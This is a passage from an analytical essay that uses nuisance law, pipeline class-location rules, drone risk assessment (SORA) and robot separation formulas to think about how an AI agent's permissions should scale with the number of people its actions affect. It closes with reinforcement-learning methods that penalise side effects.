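The engineers who devised location classes in 1955 applied them when a pipeline was built. According to *Pipeline Safety* (2026), a final rule from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the 1968 edition of the industry code was the first to require operators to respond to later population growth. Federal regulators adopted the same principle in 1970.

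Even so, the rules make some allowance for pipes that were there first. Under eCFR's *Change in class location* (2026), an existing pipe in satisfactory condition that has passed a test at high enough pressure may run at up to 60 percent of its yield strength in Class 3, where a new pipe would be designed for 50 percent. The example pipe could run at up to 975 psi instead of 812.5, provided the test reached about 1,462 psi. An operator without such a test could carry one out, reduce the pressure or replace the pipe with a stronger one.

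Since March 2026, when homes turn a Class 1 or 2 location into Class 3, an operator can also keep the old pressure in return for closer supervision. A pipe designed for Class 1 may stay at up to 72 percent of its yield strength, so the example pipe could continue at 1,170 psi. Within 24 months the operator must inspect the pipe and repair serious defects, test it to at least 1.25 times its operating pressure, and have valves on both sides of the segment that can limit the damage from a rupture. After that, the operator must patrol the pipe monthly, survey it for leaks four times a year and check the location class annually.

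The exclusions listed in PHMSA's *2026 Class Change Rule Fact Sheet* (2026) include bare pipe, pipe with certain kinds of seam, and segments where cracking has caused a leak or rupture in service. A pipe also loses the option if it leaks or ruptures while covered by it. PHMSA expects the change to save $461 million a year, and says it allowed similar arrangements by special permit for two decades with no failures on the segments concerned. That record is encouraging, but those operators had applied for permits and accepted extra conditions, so their pipes may have been safer than average to start with.

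The operator initially pays for whichever option it chooses, and the house builder pays nothing under these rules. In terms of the feedlot example, the builder gets something close to a free injunction and has little reason to choose another site. The rule is easier to defend for pipelines because a rupture is much more dangerous than a smell. It could kill people who never knew the pipe was there, and giving them less protection because they arrived second would be hard to justify.

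### Agents as newcomers

Most agents arrive in places that people already use, such as a forum whose members have been there for years. The agent's principal then cannot argue that these people came to the nuisance.

Being there first gives the forum's members only a limited advantage. Coming to the nuisance is a doctrine that helps a defendant who was there first, and it has never given earlier residents a veto over everything new. The members would still have to show that the agent's interference was substantial and unreasonable, though their earlier arrival could strengthen the case for making the principal deal with the interference. Judge Jasen argued similarly in a 1970 dissent, reprinted by Open Casebook, about a cement plant near Albany. The company knew it had neighbours when the plant began production in 1962, so Jasen thought it should have to develop better ways of controlling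 its dust.

The feedlot figures also work for an AI agent. Suppose the agent's constant changes to a shared program would cost its existing users 120 in failures, or 80 if they rewrote their own systems to cope. The agent's principal could avoid the problem by paying 30 for the agent to work on a separate copy. If the users have to cope at their own expense, the principal will not spend the 30. If the principal has to pay for their rewriting, it will use the separate copy. A permission could have the same effect without a lawsuit if it kept the agent out of the shared version until the principal agreed to cover the users' costs.

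However, existing users should not always get their way. One person's ten-year-old script could hold up an improvement that thousands of newer users want. If a platform gave special protection to anyone who already depended on a program, some people would also make themselves dependent on it unnecessarily to gain that protection. It is also hard to see why an agent should be freer to destroy the data of someone who joined last week than that of a long-standing user, and the pipeline rules give new and old houses equal weight.

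### When the agent was there first

Sometimes the agent was there first, as when it was already changing a small program freely before any stranger relied on it. A rule based on density would gradually take away that freedom as more people used the program.

A reasonable alternative, suggested by the 2026 pipeline option, would let the agent keep its permission if its principal accepted more supervision, such as trying each change on a small group of users first and keeping a tested way to undo it. The principal would also recount the users every year and lose the option after a serious failure. This would suit an owner who has the resources for these checks, but one who maintains the program as a hobby might find it easier to let the agent do less.

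Places built for agents are harder cases. Agents in one marketplace might buy and sell small data-cleaning jobs, sending thousands of messages a minute. A year after it opens, a few hundred people join to offer the same service and find they cannot keep up with the listings. Lord Neuberger's qualification would count against them, since the traffic had bothered nobody until they started using the marketplace in a new way. It seems fair to expect them to put up with the pace or use a filter.

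If the company running the marketplace had advertised it to people, however, the company would be in much the same position as Del Webb, which made money by selling homes near Spur's feedlot. The agents' principals would be closer to Spur. If the newcomers needed a slower feed, or the agents had to send fewer messages, the company ought to pay for the change. But a principal who sets up agents on a service that is obviously trying to attract people has less of a claim to compensation, for the same reason as a feedlot owner on the edge of a growing city.

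The company might instead ask people to accept the traffic when they sign up. Open Casebook mentions a 2008 Georgia case in which a claim over stray golf balls failed because an easement, a right over the land, expressly allowed them. A sign-up agreement is better evidence of consent than arriving second, as long as the terms say plainly what the agents do. Few people read such terms closely, so a mention of automated activity in the middle of a long document should count as only weak evidence.

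Being there first should matter much less when the harm is serious. Lord Neuberger's qualification does not cover physical damage, and the Kansas statute makes an exception for farming that endangers public health and safety. Similarly, an agent that was there first would not be justified in emptying a newcomer's account.

### Copies and new versions

Suppose a principal connected an agent to a forum in 2024 and has replaced the underlying model four times since. It is not obvious which agent, if any, was there before the members who joined in 2025.

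Courts in land cases avoid most of this difficulty by attaching priority to an activity in a place, regardless of who carries it on. Spur bought the feedlots in 1960, after Webb had started building, but the court did not treat Spur as the newcomer. By the same reasoning, a new model that does the same work at the same rate for the same principal could keep whatever priority the old one had. A copy of the model that starts work for somebody else on another forum would have no priority there.

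The growth in activity is a bigger problem. In the spring of 1959, when Webb began planning Sun City, the two feedlots held about 8,000 cattle, and by the time of the lawsuit Spur had roughly three times as many. The court did not say whether Webb should pay less because of this growth. The starting number is also open to argument, because *Nuisance Indemnification*, a law review note on the case, cites Spur's brief for a figure of up to 13,000 cattle before the 1960 purchase.

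Lord Neuberger's condition would work better for agents than the Kansas allowance for expansion. Under his condition, the interference must be no worse than it was when the newcomer changed the use of her land. A farmer needs land, feed and cattle to triple a herd, but a principal may only need to pay for computing to run a thousand more copies of an agent. If every copy inherited the original's priority, a principal whose one agent arrived early could justify almost any amount of later traffic. It would be more sensible to protect only the total activity across all copies when the newcomers arrived.

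A platform could estimate that level from its logs. It would be harder to tell whether a new version of the agent was still doing the same thing. An agent that used to correct spelling in fifty posts a day and now rewrites whole paragraphs in the same number has in effect begun a new activity.

### Being first everywhere

Agents could also be quick enough to claim priority almost everywhere. An agent could register on every new forum within a minute of its opening, post one message and later claim to have been there before any of the human members. Students can stand in only one queue at a time and lose a night's sleep doing it, while an agent could join ten thousand with very little effort. If priority were worth having, principals would send agents to collect it, and people would find somebody's agent already in every new place.

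The English rules on long use offer a way to prevent this. A landowner can gain the right to make a noise by making it for twenty years, but only the years in which a neighbour could have sued count. The confectioner in *Sturges* had used his mortars for more than twenty years and still lost, because the noise was not a nuisance until the doctor built his consulting room. A platform could similarly ignore any time an agent spent in an empty forum and count only the time when people were there and could have objected. An agent could not shorten a required period of, say, six months by working faster.

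Twenty years would be far too long for most software, though the right period is hard to determine. English law also requires that the activity was not secret, because neighbours cannot have accepted something they did not know about. Many agents post from accounts that look like anyone else's. Unless an agent is clearly labelled, people may have failed to complain only because they did not realise it was there.

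## Turning a headcount into a limit: drones and factory robots

A platform that decides to give nobody extra protection for arriving first must still decide how much less an agent may do around five thousand people than around fifty. Aviation regulators have answered that question for drones, which often fly with little human control over people who never agreed to be flown over.

An international group of regulators called JARUS developed the main method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The current version, 2.5, appeared in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adapts it for the European Union in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA covers flights of intermediate risk. Small drones that stay low and within the pilot's sight mostly don't need the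 assessment, and the riskiest flights, including any with passengers, need approval much as a conventional aircraft does.

### From a map to a risk class

The operator first marks the area at risk, which includes the space where the drone will normally fly, a margin around it for getting back on course when something goes wrong, and a buffer on the ground where the drone should come down if the operator loses control. The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's flight height. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Determining Population Density* (2026) uses the same three layers.

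Next, the operator uses a population map to find the highest population density in that area. That density, together with the drone's size and top speed, determines a ground risk class from 1 to 10. The table shows the classes for a drone up to 3 metres across with a top speed of up to 35 metres per second. The last column shows the level of assurance the operator needs if crewed aircraft almost never use the airspace.

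| People per square km | Typical surroundings | Ground risk class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants only | Closed-off ground | 1 | I |
| Under 5 | Forest, desert, large farms | 3 | II |
| Under 50 | Small farms | 4 | III |
| Under 500 | Homes on large plots | 5 | IV |
| Under 5,000 | Suburbs | 6 | V |
| Under 50,000 | City centres | 7 | VI |
| Over 50,000 | Crowds | 8 | Outside the method |

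The operator can then subtract points for precautions, with each point generally representing a cut in risk of about 90 percent. Shelter is worth one or two points if most of the people below are inside buildings the drone would not break through. Restricting when and where the drone flies can also earn one or two points, and so can a parachute or something else that softens the impact. Watching the ground during the flight is worth one point. A 3-metre drone over a suburb starts in class 6, so one point for shelter and one for a parachute would bring it down to class 4.

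As a general rule, EASA rates a precaution by how well it works or by how strong the evidence for it is, whichever is weaker. An excellent parachute therefore earns no credit if the only evidence is the operator's own declaration. For the strongest rating, the authority or a body it appoints has to verify the claim.

The final ground class, combined with a separate rating for the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft, gives an assurance level from I to VI. In the busiest airspace, even a flight over empty land needs level VI. The method doesn't cover flights with a final ground class above 7, so the operator has to change the plan or seek the kind of approval that conventional aircraft need.

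The assurance level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as maintenance, training and human error. It also determines who vouches for the drone's design. At levels I to III, the authority may accept a statement from the designer. Level IV requires an EASA report verifying the design, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, the formal approval of an aircraft's design.

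### The arithmetic behind the classes

The method aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have nothing to do with the flight. JARUS chose that figure so that drones would pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aircraft do. Annex F, the technical part of SORA, connects the target to population density with a model that, in simplified form, is:

expected deaths per flight hour = L × D × A × p

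L is how often the operator loses control per flight hour. D is the number of people per square kilometre, A is the area a crash would hit, and p is the chance that someone in that area dies.

EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives the area as 65 square metres for a drone up to 3 metres across. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* (2024), by the Dutch transport inspectorate ILT, assumes for simplicity that anyone the drone hits will die, so p equals 1.

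At 400 people per square kilometre, an area of 65 square metres contains 0.026 people on average, so to meet the target the operator can lose control at most once in about 26,000 hours. At 4,000 people per square kilometre, the same area contains 0.26 people, and the permitted rate falls to a tenth, or once in about 260,000 hours.

The drone also moves from class 5 to class 6 when the population density rises from 400 people per square kilometre to 4,000. Each step up the scale represents roughly ten times as much exposure, whether from more people or a bigger drone. A drone up to 1 metre across hits only 6.5 square metres, so over 4,000 people per square kilometre it is in class 5, the same class as the larger drone over 400 people per square kilometre.

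The assurance levels follow the same pattern. ILT assumes that an operator at level I loses control once in ten flight hours, and that this becomes ten times rarer with each level, reaching once in a million hours at level VI. For the 3-metre drone with no credits and little air traffic, 400 people leads to level IV, or once in 10,000 hours, and 4,000 leads to level V, or once in 100,000. These rounded rates are about 2.6 times looser than the calculation above allows, but that gap is much smaller than the tenfold difference between levels.

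Nobody could check most of these rates by test-flying the drone, since 260,000 hours is nearly thirty years of non-stop flight. EASA describes the assurance level as a set of requirements and evidence, not a quantity. In effect, regulators are assuming that an operator who meets level V's requirements will lose control about ten times less often than one who meets level IV's. The formula determines how much safer the flight should be, but the choice of requirements to achieve that relies on engineering judgement.

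Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, complained that the documents for the previous version did not explain how its steps used the underlying equations. Version 2.5 partly addresses this complaint by using numerical population densities and basing its classes on the model in Annex F.

### More people, more proof

Pipeline operators often have to cut the pressure when people move in nearby, but a drone operator can usually keep the same route and speed by proving that the flight is safer. This is an advantage because it gives the operator a reason to buy a better parachute or train its staff, which a flat ban above some density would not. But small operators may in practice be unable to fly over the suburb, because a type certificate is hard for them to get.

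People who take part in the flight do not count towards the density. EASA expects them to give explicit, informed consent. If they are the only people in the area, the 3-metre drone gets class 1, and the operator is responsible for keeping everyone else out. Someone who recently moved into a house under an established drone route has not consented and counts in full, so people do not lose protection by coming to the nuisance.

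Very light drones are close to exempt. A single drone that weighs 250 grams or less and has a top speed of 25 metres per second or less is in class 1 at any population density, unless it flies over an assembly of people. del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025), in *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, work through a flight over a city with up to 50,000 residents per square kilometre. A small drone just over 250 grams would be in class 6 there, while one just under would be in class 1. A threshold is sensible because assessing every toy would waste time, but a few grams make little difference to the danger, and manufacturers have a strong incentive to design drones just under the limit.

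The method also leaves out most of what nuisance law is about. It covers sudden accidents that might kill someone and expressly excludes harm that builds up over time. National authorities may separately consider privacy, community disruption or financial loss, but none of these changes the risk class. A 200-gram drone that hovers outside the same bedroom window every evening would be in class 1, even though its owner might well lose a nuisance case.

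Concentrating on deaths is practical. EASA points out that a fatal injury is well defined and almost always reported, so the risk is easy to express as a number. The formula would be much harder to use if regulators first had to agree on how to weigh lesser harms, such as a ruined evening, against a death. A software agent's typical mistakes are closer to these lesser harms.

### Which density to use

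Operators used to average the population density over a whole flight, according to *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, an article by the engineering consultancy Egis. A one-hour flight by the 3-metre drone might spend 58 minutes over farmland with 40 people per square kilometre and two minutes over a suburb with 4,000. The average is 172, which would put the drone in class 5. Version 2.5 uses the peak of 4,000, which puts the drone in class 6.

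If the drone is equally likely to fail at any moment, the average gives the better estimate of how many people the flight will kill. Annex F still rejects it, and Egis explains why. Averaging suits crewed aviation, where the main concern is for passengers, who are at risk throughout the flight. People on the ground are at risk only while the drone is near them. Under an average, a drone reliable enough only for thinly populated country would be allowed to fly over the suburb. The operator could also lower the average by adding an hour over empty fields, which would not make the suburb any safer.

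Using the peak also puts a drone that crosses the corner of a suburb for ten seconds in the same starting class as one that circles above it all day. Egis has studied how the time people spend at risk could affect the class, using circles with a radius of 191 metres along the flight path. del Estal Herrero and colleagues suggest letting operators claim credit for short exposure more easily while the industry is young, and withdrawing that flexibility later. Some allowance for time seems fair, but only if someone also counts the short crossings over the suburb each year.

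A drone's class also depends on the size of the map squares used to measure population density. EASA suggests squares of 200 by 200 metres for flights up to about 150 metres high, and bigger ones for higher flights. Del Estal Herrero and colleagues object that these do not suit very low flights, such as those for inspecting structures or spraying crops. They did not test this, and all three worked for drone companies, but an example shows how the problem could arise. Thirty people working in a packing shed in one corner of a 200-metre square give the whole square a density of 750 people per square kilometre. A 3-metre drone spraying the opposite corner from a height of 5 metres would then be in class 6, rather than class 3 without the shed, although it could hardly reach the shed if it failed.

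An operator can offer better evidence, such as satellite images or a site inspection, and the authority may accept it. Undercounts are more worrying because the operator has less reason to report them. Census-based maps mostly show where people live, so an industrial estate can look empty at midday when it is full of workers. EASA lets authorities identify such places and correct the figures.

Outside the buffer, the method does use an average. A drone that escapes could come down almost anywhere, so the operator works out how far it could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. A drone with a top speed of 35 metres per second could fly 6.3 kilometres. The average density within that distance, along with any outdoor crowd within 1 kilometre, determines how reliably the operator must keep the drone from escaping. ILT estimates that 90 percent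 of drones that go out of control will crash inside the planned area and its buffer.

Operators may be tempted to manipulate an average here too, and EASA tells them not to mark out airspace they don't intend to use just to change which people count as neighbours. People will probably try to redraw the area in similar ways wherever limits are set by headcount.

### The American proposal

The United States has not finished its own rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed one, Part 108, in August 2025. It would divide the ground into five categories by population density. SORA's table has seven rows, including closed-off ground.

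The American proposal also uses density to help decide which aircraft gives way. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that crewed aircraft which do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. This would not apply over places in the highest density category, around take-offs and landings at airports and heliports, or in the controlled airspace around larger airports. A drone would therefore lose the priority over a dense city centre that it has over the countryside, and better paperwork would not restore it. This is closer to the rule proposed for AI agents.

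The details could still change. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on the right-of-way provisions, and a later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still there after the legal deadline of December 7.

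### People in sparsely populated places

Limiting the number of expected deaths can leave people in sparsely populated places at greater risk. Suppose drones fly evenly over one square kilometre, and their operator uses the whole allowance of one expected death per million flight hours. If 4,000 people live there, each has a 1 in 4 billion chance of dying in any hour of flight. If only 400 live there, each person's chance is ten times higher, at 1 in 400 million, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

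Operators also have a reason to route drones over quieter places, because the drones need less assurance there. This may well reduce total deaths, but it does so by sending more flights over people with weaker protection.

A density rule limits collective risk, the total harm expected across everyone exposed, but may not limit individual risk, the harm expected for any one person. Jiang and colleagues define individual risk as the yearly chance that an average person who stays unprotected at one spot will be killed. This chance does not depend on how many other people are there. The Netherlands limits individual risk to one in a million a year in populated areas around hazardous installations, transport routes and airports. Under the same cap, the drones in the example could fly for 4,000 hours a year over the larger population but only 400 over the smaller one.

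A yearly cap would also deal with Jiang and colleagues' main complaint, that none of the European or American methods they examined limited the total risk from many flights. They were writing about the earlier version of SORA, but the target in version 2.5 is still a rate per flight hour. If drones flew over a city for a million hours a year and only just met the target, they would kill about one person a year even though every flight complied.

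American rules for rocket launches limit both the risk to the public as a whole and the risk to each person. Under section 450.101 of the federal aviation and space regulations, the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the general public must not exceed 0.0001 per launch. The chance of any one member of the public becoming a casualty cannot exceed 1 in a million per launch.

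When people share the risk of a launch equally, the individual cap is stricter than the collective limit if there are fewer than 100 of them. If only 20 people live nearby, the collective limit alone would allow each of them a risk of 1 in 200,000, and the individual cap reduces that to 1 in a million. If 10,000 people share the risk, the collective limit already keeps each person's risk to 1 in 100 million, so the individual cap makes no difference.

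Both limits apply to each launch separately, though. A person living beside a busy site could face the maximum risk fifty times in a year, for a total risk of about 1 in 20,000. The Dutch approach of counting risk by the year is better for anyone who can't easily move away.

Without an individual cap, a density limit for AI agents would resemble public nuisance law without private nuisance claims. It would give the least protection to the lone user of an obscure program.

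Collective risk can also be measured in ways other than expected deaths. Some countries set stricter limits on accidents that could kill many people at once. Jiang and colleagues describe limits of the form C / nᵃ on the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least n people, where C sets the overall strictness. In Britain a is 1, so the limit for accidents that kill at least ten people is a tenth of the limit for accidents that kill at least one. In the Netherlands a is 2, so it is a hundredth. Jiang and colleagues prefer expected deaths as a common measure because countries disagree about a. The choice of measure hardly matters for a small drone, which will rarely kill ten people, but it would matter for anything that can harm all its users at once.

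### Robots that respond to the nearest person

The drone operator does most of these calculations before take-off. A factory robot can make them continually while it works. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track where people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone gets too close. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a formula for the minimum distance in 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. It has since moved that material into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The formula is:

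S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the distance the robot must keep from a person. Sₕ is how far the person could walk towards the robot before the robot stops. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C allows for an arm or other part of the body reaching in before the sensors detect it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. If the system doesn't measure how fast people are moving, the calculation uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

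A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second might need 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake. In those 0.4 seconds a person could walk 0.64 metres, and the robot would travel 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 while braking. With another 0.20 metres for reach and 0.10 for the two measurement errors, the robot must stay 1.19 metres from the person. At half the speed and with the same braking force, it stops sooner and needs only 0.79 metres. If somebody is standing 1 metre away, the robot can keep working at half speed but not at full speed.

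The number of people does not appear in the formula. Ten people standing 3 metres away do not slow the robot, but one person at 1 metre does. Crowding still has an effect because it makes it more likely that somebody is close. If people were scattered at random, someone would be within 1.19 metres of a given point about 4 percent of the time with one person per 100 square metres of floor, and about 36 percent of the time with one per 10 square metres. The robot therefore works more slowly as the room fills up, without anybody setting a limit on density. A person alone with the robot gets the same protection as a person in a crowd, which the drone target does not guarantee.

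This depends on the sensors detecting everyone in time and on the robot being safe once it stops. Both are reasonable to expect of a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. But a drone that cuts its motors falls on whoever is underneath, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

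## Counting the people affected online

A factory robot's sensors need to cover only the few metres around it, because its arm cannot hurt anyone on the other side of the building. But an agent that edits published software could harm people anywhere, many of whom will never have heard of the program it is editing.

### What distance does

On land, distance from the source helps determine who can claim for a nuisance. Noise from a small source in the open loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so an engine that produces 70 decibels at 100 metres produces about 52 at 800. Anyone can find the people exposed by walking outwards from the engine and looking for houses. Beyond some distance the noise is too faint to be a substantial interference, so the people there have no claim. This limits the number of possible claimants without a judge having to choose between them.

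A faulty software update does as much damage far from its publisher as it does nearby. The publisher often can't tell who has installed the program, because other companies build copies of it into their own products. If everyone whose system failed could object to the update, there might be a million objectors, and no physical boundary would show who belongs to the group.

Online, people can work out who is affected without relying on distance, but somebody has to keep logs that show who uses the program, test how badly a change affects different users, and decide how much a person must stand to lose before they count. Drone operators can start from a population map, but the nearest online equivalents cover only parts of the network.

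### Four possible counts

Suppose an agent maintains a program that schools use for pupil records, and it changes how the program stores dates of birth. It emails 40 school administrators about the change. Six thousand teachers use the program, three other programs read its files, and the records describe 90,000 pupils. The density of this action could be 40, 6,000, 3 or 90,000, depending on which group is counted.

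Recipients are the easiest to count, since the agent has the list of addresses. But one address may belong to a mailing list with 5,000 members, and a hundred others may no longer be in use. The person with most at stake may not be a recipient. If the agent sends one newspaper editor a false accusation about a head teacher, a count of recipients includes the editor but not the head teacher.

Counting users works better for an outage, which affects everyone who logs in, than for a change to one page that only a few dozen teachers open. It also leaves out people who depend on the system without having an account, such as parents waiting for a school place.

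A count of dependent software gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a program that runs the examinations for every school in the country. The three programs that read the files can therefore look negligible even if one of them is that examination program.

A system's data can describe far more people than use the system. About 270,000 people installed the personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Because the app also collected information about their friends, Facebook estimated in 2018 that the consultancy might have received data on up to 87 million people, more than 300 times as many. Counting everyone in the data can also overstate how many people are affected. For example, an agent could correct the spelling of a column heading in a database about 90,000 pupils without affecting any of them.

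The right count depends on how an action could cause harm. Recipients matter most for a message, users for an outage, dependent software for a change to shared code, and the people the data describes for a leak or deletion. Always using the highest of the four counts would be simple and cautious, but the agent would then need approval to correct the column heading.

### Direct and indirect dependents

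Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs, shows how much a count of dependent software can vary. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. In *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*, Wetter and Ringland (2021), two Google staff, found 35,863 affected packages on Maven Central, the main public collection of Java software. That was over 8 percent of its packages.

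Only about 7,000 of those packages used Log4j directly. The rest depended on it through other packages. In more than 80 percent of the affected packages, the flaw was more than one level down, and in some it was nine levels down. A maintainer who counted only direct dependents would have missed all of these, and a developer several levels away might not have known that their program contained Log4j.

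The larger figure was about twice what it should have been. It included packages that used either of two parts of Log4j, and only one part turned out to be vulnerable. The revised count was just over 17,000, or about 4 percent of the collection, which was still far more than the direct count. An agent that edits one function in a package could overcount in the same way, since many programs that include the package may never use that function.

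None of these figures is a number of people. Maven Central doesn't list companies' private software, and a single package may run in a product with millions of customers or have no users left.

Indirect counts also grow very quickly. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that installing an average package from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, meant trusting 79 others. Some popular packages reached more than 100,000 others directly or indirectly. If a permission used the number of packages reached without adjustment, an agent would probably have to ask someone before fixing even a typo in one of those popular packages.

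One reasonable adjustment would account for how soon a change reaches each developer. Many developers fix the version of each package they use, so they get a new version only when they choose to upgrade. This delay protects them somewhat as distance would, because others will usually find any fault first. Developers whose systems install every update automatically are much more exposed, even if they are the same number of levels away.

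### Neighbours on a network

Lawyers were arguing about who counts as nearby on a network long before AI agents existed. Needham describes how Canadian judges broadened the idea of a neighbour as technology let people cause annoyance from further away. A Quebec court treated two parties a kilometre and a half apart as neighbours. In Motherwell v Motherwell (1976), an Alberta court held that repeated unwanted telephone calls were a nuisance however far away the caller was, reasoning that the telephone made neighbours of people in other cities and countries. The House of Lords was more cautious in Hunter v Canary Wharf (1997), where it kept the rule that claimants need an interest in the land.

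In the United States, the argument began with spam. From the late 1990s, internet companies sued spammers for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with movable property, such as denting somebody's car. Some judges accepted that electrical signals reaching a server were physical contact with it. Dan Burk, an American law professor, objected in *The Trouble with Trespass* (2000) that almost any electronic message would then count as physical contact. A blog post, *against cyberproperty* (2008), makes the related point that networks function through contact between machines.

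Burk also doubted that the harm was to the machines. Kam (2004), in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi*, reports his remark that nobody would have complained if the spam had offered certificates for free beer. Burk suggested "nuisance to websites" as a better basis for claims because a judge could weigh the harm against the value of the activity. Nuisance also lets judges award money or restrict the activity without banning it. Needham notes that critics thought trespass left judges little choice but to shut the sender out completely.

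The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails to the company's employees over 21 months, criticising how it treated its staff. Each went to thousands of addresses, as many as 35,000 by his organisation's account. He removed anyone who asked to come off the list. But when Intel tried to block the messages, he switched to different computers, and he sent another round after the company told him in writing to stop.

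Intel sued for trespass to chattels and nuisance, then dropped the nuisance claim. The lower courts ordered Hamidi to stop sending the emails, but the California Supreme Court reversed the decision by four votes to three. Under California law, an electronic message is not a trespass to a computer unless it damages the machine or impairs how it works. Intel's computers had worked as intended. The emails' content distracted employees, but the majority held that Intel had no property right in its employees' time.

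The tort covered only harm to the equipment, and the judges compared the volume of Hamidi's emails with commercial spam. One advertiser in an earlier case had allegedly sent more than 60 million messages in ten months, and Hamidi's emails put a minuscule load on the equipment by comparison. Counting recipients would have made the interference look very serious. Six emails to 35,000 addresses is 210,000 messages, or 3,500 hours of work if each took a minute to read. That comparison is also fair, but it measures the time people lost rather than harm to the equipment.

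Kam applies the Restatement's nuisance factors to the case and concludes that Hamidi would still have won, because his criticism had some social value, recipients could easily avoid it, and a company that connects its email to the internet has to expect some unwelcome messages. Kam thinks Hamidi would have lost if he had sent nearly as much email as a commercial spammer. The number of recipients matters in this analysis, but so does how easily each can opt out. An agent that emails 35,000 people and honours every request to stop is less of a problem than one that keeps emailing fifty people who have asked it to stop.

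Adam Mossoff, another American law professor, made the fullest case for nuisance in *Spam—Oy, What a Nuisance!* (2004). In his summary, quoted in Mises Wire's *Spam as a Nuisance*, he calls on internet service providers and other affected businesses to sue the people responsible for billions of unwanted messages. According to MacLeod's *Cyber Trespass and Property Concepts* (2021), Mossoff thought trespass forced judges to pretend that spam had dispossessed a company of its network. In *E-nuisance* (2004), Kelman also argued that spam was a nuisance. Mossoff's choice of claimants is practical because a provider can add up small losses across all its customers, none of whom would sue over a minute's annoyance.

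### Objections to virtual neighbours

The usual objection is that nuisance protects land, and a server is movable property. Kam dismisses this as a formality. Needham replies that people already think of the internet as a place, and that judges can use the metaphor without believing it. But the metaphor can lead to almost any comparison. According to the majority in *Hamidi*, one dissenting judge compared Intel's email system to a plot of land, a toothbrush, a head of livestock and a mooring buoy. Brady and Stern, in *Analog Analogies*, argue that the two sides' competing comparisons show that they fundamentally disagreed about what the old tort had ever prohibited.

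A platform writing rules for agents can ignore the question of land because it isn't bound by the limits of a tort, but another difficulty in Needham's account is harder to ignore. Needham argues that people don't have to be neighbours before the law steps in, because judges make them neighbours by recognising the nuisance between them. This lets the law reach new kinds of harm, but it means distance no longer helps to decide whose annoyance counts. Calling someone a neighbour doesn't help either if the word covers anyone an agent seriously annoys.

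The owner of a server can also block a sender or require a password, whereas a householder can't simply block smoke. This weakens the case for making people tolerate unwanted messages as part of living close together. But blocking doesn't always protect people. Hamidi got round Intel's blocks, and the developers who used Log4j had no reason to block software they had chosen to install.

Trespass also has defenders. Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote in support of Intel, wanted owners to have the same control over a server as over land, and expected them to negotiate access wherever it was worthwhile. Mark Lemley, who wrote for a group of other professors, answered that hundreds of millions of users would then need permission from everyone they wrote to and from the owner of every server their messages passed through. MacLeod thinks trespass can still work online if judges stop applying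 the version designed for movable goods to every case.

### Measuring effects instead of heads

Some computer scientists have tried to make agents careful without counting the people affected. Their methods apply to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually covers only the task, so the agent has no reason to avoid breaking other things while doing it.

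Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, add a penalty for actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. Leaving out a scaling term, the new reward is:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ is the future reward the agent could expect if it took that action and then pursued some other goal i as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In one simulated test room, the shortest route to the target pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. That changes what the agent could do later, so the penalty makes a longer route more attractive. The other goals could even be random and unrelated to boxes.

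*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested the method in a more complicated game. With a single randomly generated extra goal, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

This penalty protects the agent's own options, which can differ from other people's. If an agent locks everyone else out of a shared folder but keeps its own access, it can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty may be close to zero.

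Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2021) deal with this more directly in *Be Considerate*. Their agent's reward includes how well others will be able to do once the agent has finished. In the simplest version, the reward at the final step is:

r′ = α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here r is the agent's ordinary reward and s′ is the situation it leaves behind. Each V estimates how much reward somebody else could expect from that situation, and P(V) is the probability that this estimate is right. γ discounts the future slightly. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's prospects.

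Because the probabilities add up to 1, this version uses an average, so a thousand people who would each lose the same amount count no more than one of them. But the method also allows a separate weight for each person affected, which makes the number of people matter.

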